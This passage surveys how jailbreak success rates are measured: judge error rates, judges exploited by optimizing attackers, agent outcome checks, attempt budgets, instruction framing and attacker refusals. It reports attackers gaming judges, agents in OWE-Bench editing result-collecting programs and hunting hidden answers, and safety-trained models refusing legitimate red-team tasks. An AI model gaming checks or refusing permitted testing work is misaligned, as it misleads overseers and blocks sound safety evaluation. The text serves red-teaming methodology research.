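Several studies from 2026 checked judges against human labels. They include *AI Security Leaderboard*, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on the same data. The two rates below for each of Mu's methods are calculated from the published accuracy and related scores.

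| Study | Judge | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Three evaluators combined | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| Mu | JADES, which scores the answer to each part of a request | 4% | 8% |
| Mu | JailbreakBench's single overall verdict | 12% | 25% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | GPT-4 | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | Keyword search | 53.2% | 13.2% |
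| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Several evaluators combined | 37.9% | 16.4% |

Even at 2.3%, the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one false break on 69% of goals. The real figure would probably be lower, because an unbreakable target would mostly give plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the replies in some of these samples. Mu's figures, for example, come from 330 replies that include no refusals.

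If testers know both error rates, they can estimate their effect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the expected success rate for single attempts as

reported rate = (1 − m) × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, m is the share of successes the judge misses and f is its false-alarm rate. With the MLCommons judge, a target that never fails would have a measured failure rate of 38%, and one that fails 10% of the time would have a measured rate of 42%. The benchmark therefore grades each system against a fixed reference instead of by its absolute rate.

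Relative grading works only if the judge makes similar errors on every target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes two targets against which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge misses 24% of successful attacks on the first target and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, the reported success rate is 46%. If it misses 10% and miscounts 30% on the second, the reported rate is 60%, and the second target looks much weaker although the two are equally safe.

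A judge's error rate in one study may also not apply to another. Chao and colleagues found that Llama Guard rarely marked harmless answers as unsafe, whereas *MultiBreak* (2026) reports many such errors. When *MultiBreak* used two newer judges on the same two targets, the attack success rates from the two judges differed by about 30%.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found the opposite error in small judges. Those with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of replies but underreported jailbreaks more than twentyfold. They tended to classify an answer as evasive if the request was framed as fiction or set in the past. The overall agreement rate obscured this error because most replies were refusals, which the judges recognized.

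### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how judges perform on the output of real attacks. People labeled 6,642 replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, drawn from four open-weight targets. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two categories, but it also reports that most replies received low harm ratings, which fits the counts.) The human labelers did not apply a strict standard, since they counted partial compliance as harmful and did not require the information to be correct.

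Four other judges averaged 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures) on a balanced sample of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%. Judges do better in ordinary use, because this sample left out the many refusals that StrongREJECT had not flagged, but the flagged replies determine a success rate.

Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts per goal, was especially prone to false alarms, in which the judge flags a harmless reply as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were actually harmful. If a study of self-reflection uses Best-of-N as a control, false alarms may inflate the control's success rate more than the reflecting attacker's, which would make reflection look less useful than it is.

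Adding more judges did not solve the problem. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. Reviewing reported successes by hand also takes little work, because a test with 100 goals has at most 100 of them to read. Finding successes the judges missed is much harder, because they are scattered among thousands of apparent failures.

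An attacker that optimizes a judge's score may exploit the judge's mistakes. GCG-REINFORCE, one attack in the study, uses a judge's feedback to guide its search. When it was run against Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The figure was 64% for GCG, a similar attack that does not use a judge. These results cover only one judge and one target model, but across the attacks studied, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as optimization continued.

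*The Attacker Moves Second* reports a simpler case, in which an attacker trained by reinforcement learning earned a high score through repetition that revealed nothing about the defence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar problem outside red-teaming, where a system that revised prompts learned to fill every answer with words that the judge scored highly. That judge agreed exactly with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its developers used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

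### ADVERSA's three judges

*ADVERSA* describes a small pilot that Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues ran in 2026 to measure disagreement between judges. An attacker pursued five goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each pairing of goal and model. The same three models then scored every reply from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A jailbreak required at least two scores of 4 or more.

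Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and all three judges agreed on each one. But across all replies, pairs of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues say this confirms that judges are unreliable in adversarial tests. That conclusion seems too strong, because most disagreements were between a hard refusal and a soft one, neither of which counts as a success. The judges could also have been wrong where they all agreed, since the pilot had no human labels and judges can share the same mistakes.

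Three of the four jailbreaks came in the first round, before the attacker had any failure to learn from. The fourth came in the second round, after the attacker reframed its request. The pilot ran only one conversation per pairing, so it cannot establish how much revision helps or which target is safest.

### Checking what an agent did

When the target is an agent, a judge can inspect its actions and their results. Mao and colleagues' judges looked at the agent's actions and the final state of its environment, and Kang and colleagues also checked the environment. If the attack's goal is to make the agent send a file to an outside address, a program can check whether the file was sent, which avoids false alarms from replies that only sound harmful.

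However, such a program detects only what its author thought to check. If an agent leaks the file by another route, the harm is the same, but the test records a failed attack and the defence looks stronger. The program can also record a false success if an agent satisfies the check without doing the task. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering agents, looked for this kind of cheating, which included editing the program that collected results and searching for hidden answers. Language models read every trial, and people checked each reported case against the agent's commands. Red-teamers could audit their successes in the same way.

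### When success rates can be compared

Even a perfect judge would not make all success rates comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that two rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity. It gives the example of a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% based on the best of 392 attempts, while another scored 31% based on a single attempt. The difference in counting could have produced much of this gap.

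The researchers then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without disguising them, drew 50 replies to each at a high temperature, and counted a request as successful if any of its replies was. The success rate was 83%. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single undisguised attempt on the same model, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 83% may be false positives that accumulated over the 50 attempts. Still, a new attack that scores 80% when any success in 50 attempts counts may be no better than asking the same question repeatedly.

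Many of those requests were also not very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Including such requests makes a target model look weaker than it is, because legitimate answers are counted as failures.

Unclear counting rules can have a similar effect. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent, built by the security company Dreadnode, that chooses and runs attacks from a plain-language request. The agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, and the paper reports a success rate of 85%. However, 401 attacks (59.5%) produced full jailbreaks, 20 produced partial compliance and 253 ended in refusals.

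The paper does not explain how the 85% was calculated, but dividing the 573 "findings" by the 674 attacks gives the same figure. If it was calculated this way, it includes 152 low-severity findings from attacks that the paper also lists as refusals. The same Kimi model wrote and judged the attacks, which adds to the uncertainty. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate severity, and their system lets people correct its verdicts.

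A single success also doesn't show how reliable an attack is. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* therefore recommends running each attack many times in fresh conversations. Suppose two attackers each write ten attacks, and both sets have an average success rate of 50%. The first attacker's attacks might each work half the time, while five of the second's always work and the other five never do. Trying each attack once could give both attackers the same score. But someone who can plant only one injection would prefer one of the second attacker's reliable attacks, and a developer would want to defend against those first.

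An attack success rate measured with one budget of attempts cannot easily be converted to a rate for another, because goals differ in difficulty. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models these differences with five numbers for each target. Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request, and it predicted success rates at 10,000 versions. The predictions held with two different judges. But the model covers only independent attempts, and the paper explicitly excludes methods such as PAIR, so testers should measure success at several budgets when attackers learn from earlier attempts.

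### How much the instructions matter

The instructions testers give the attacker also influence the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues varied these instructions while keeping the attacker, the attack method (PAIR) and the judge the same.

They began with five sets of instructions that organizations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five open-weight targets. This produced 20,812 usable results, with the following success rates per attempt:

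| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of harmful behavior | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Poorly chosen instructions can therefore make a target look stronger. The 7-point gap for examples is about as large as the six-goal difference Chao and colleagues found when they removed PAIR's self-reflection. A test of reflection could easily produce the wrong result if the attackers with and without it received different instructions.

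The causes of these differences are less certain. The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the original texts, so those comparisons are between five documents that also differ in many other ways. The statistical model also has no term for the individual version of the instructions, so it treats thousands of results from 45 versions as largely separate evidence. This probably makes the findings look more certain than they are.

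Detailed instructions had different effects on different targets. On GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% when the instructions named only that category and about 5% when they were more specific. The narrow instructions make this model look more resistant to attack, but the two tests may measure different things, since an attacker with a broad goal can succeed by obtaining milder content.

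Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions explain nearly as much of the variation in attack success as the choice of target. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, while a typical change of target multiplied them by 1.31. But when they added a proprietary frontier model to the targets, the factor for a change of target rose to about 5.7. On that model alone, the length of the instructions made no significant difference.

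The choice of instructions thus seems to matter in close comparisons but much less when one target is far more robust than another. In either case, the researchers sensibly recommend that testers publish their instructions, or at least describe them.

### Attackers that refuse

An attacker's own safety training can prevent it from testing the target. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues say that ordinary models refuse about 85% of requests to write attacks. If an attacker refuses 17 of 20 requests, only three attacks reach the target. If each of those has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 27%, compared with 88% for 20 attacks, so the defence looks much stronger than it is.

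To avoid this, they trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of examples of attacks. Owiredu-Ashley writes in the single-author version of *ADVERSA* (2026) that this eliminated the attacker's refusals, but the pilot recorded three, all in conversations with Gemini. Each refusal still counted against the ten-round limit. The researchers point out that Gemini's one jailbreak in five conversations is therefore not directly comparable with Claude's two.

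The trained attacker had another weakness, which the researchers call *attacker drift*. In preliminary conversations of 30 rounds, it gradually abandoned its goal and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Shortening the conversations and telling the attacker to stay on task reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers interpret the low compliance scores in later rounds as a sign that targets recognize persistent attacks. Attacker drift could also explain the low scores, since a target has nothing harmful to comply with if the attacker has stopped attacking.

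In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (May 2026), Dheekonda says that the agent that organizes Dreadnode's tests sometimes refuses legitimate work because its underlying model interprets the tester's goal as harmful. Heavily safety-trained frontier models refuse to prepare attacks in sensitive categories such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the Llama Scout study used a Kimi model as attacker and judge.

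Changing models helped, since the study obtained results on self-harm. But Dheekonda told Help Net Security that comprehensive tests on weapons and child safety were still in progress. The categories with the most serious possible harms may therefore receive the least testing. He gives no refusal rates, so the size of this gap is unknown.

Counting refused tasks as failed attacks makes the target look stronger in these categories, while dropping those tasks means the overall success rate covers only the less sensitive categories. Refusals also vary with the attacker's settings. Feffer and colleagues turned off their attacker's reasoning because the model refused when reasoning was on, and Kang and colleagues found that targets often refused to write attacks against themselves. OpenAI could use a "helpful-only" model for GPT-Red, but outside testers usually cannot get one.

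### What a reader needs to know about a success rate

A published success rate is hard to interpret without the following facts:

| Fact to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The goals | Harmless requests make a target look weaker. |
| The counting rule | The rate may refer to attempts, attacks or goals, and may include partial compliance. |
| The attempt budget | More attempts raise the rate, while a small budget can hide a weakness. |
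| Best-of-N with the same budget and judge | Without it, the benefit of learning from failures is unknown. |
| The judge's false alarms and misses for this target and attack | False alarms make a defence look weaker, and misses make it look stronger. |
| The attacker's model and instructions | A weak attacker or unsuitable instructions make a defence look stronger. |
| The attacker's refusals in each category | A target may appear safe where the attacker hardly tested it. |
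| The defences in place, and whether the attacker adapted to them | A static test can make a defence look stronger, while a test without the usual protections can make the deployed system look weaker. |
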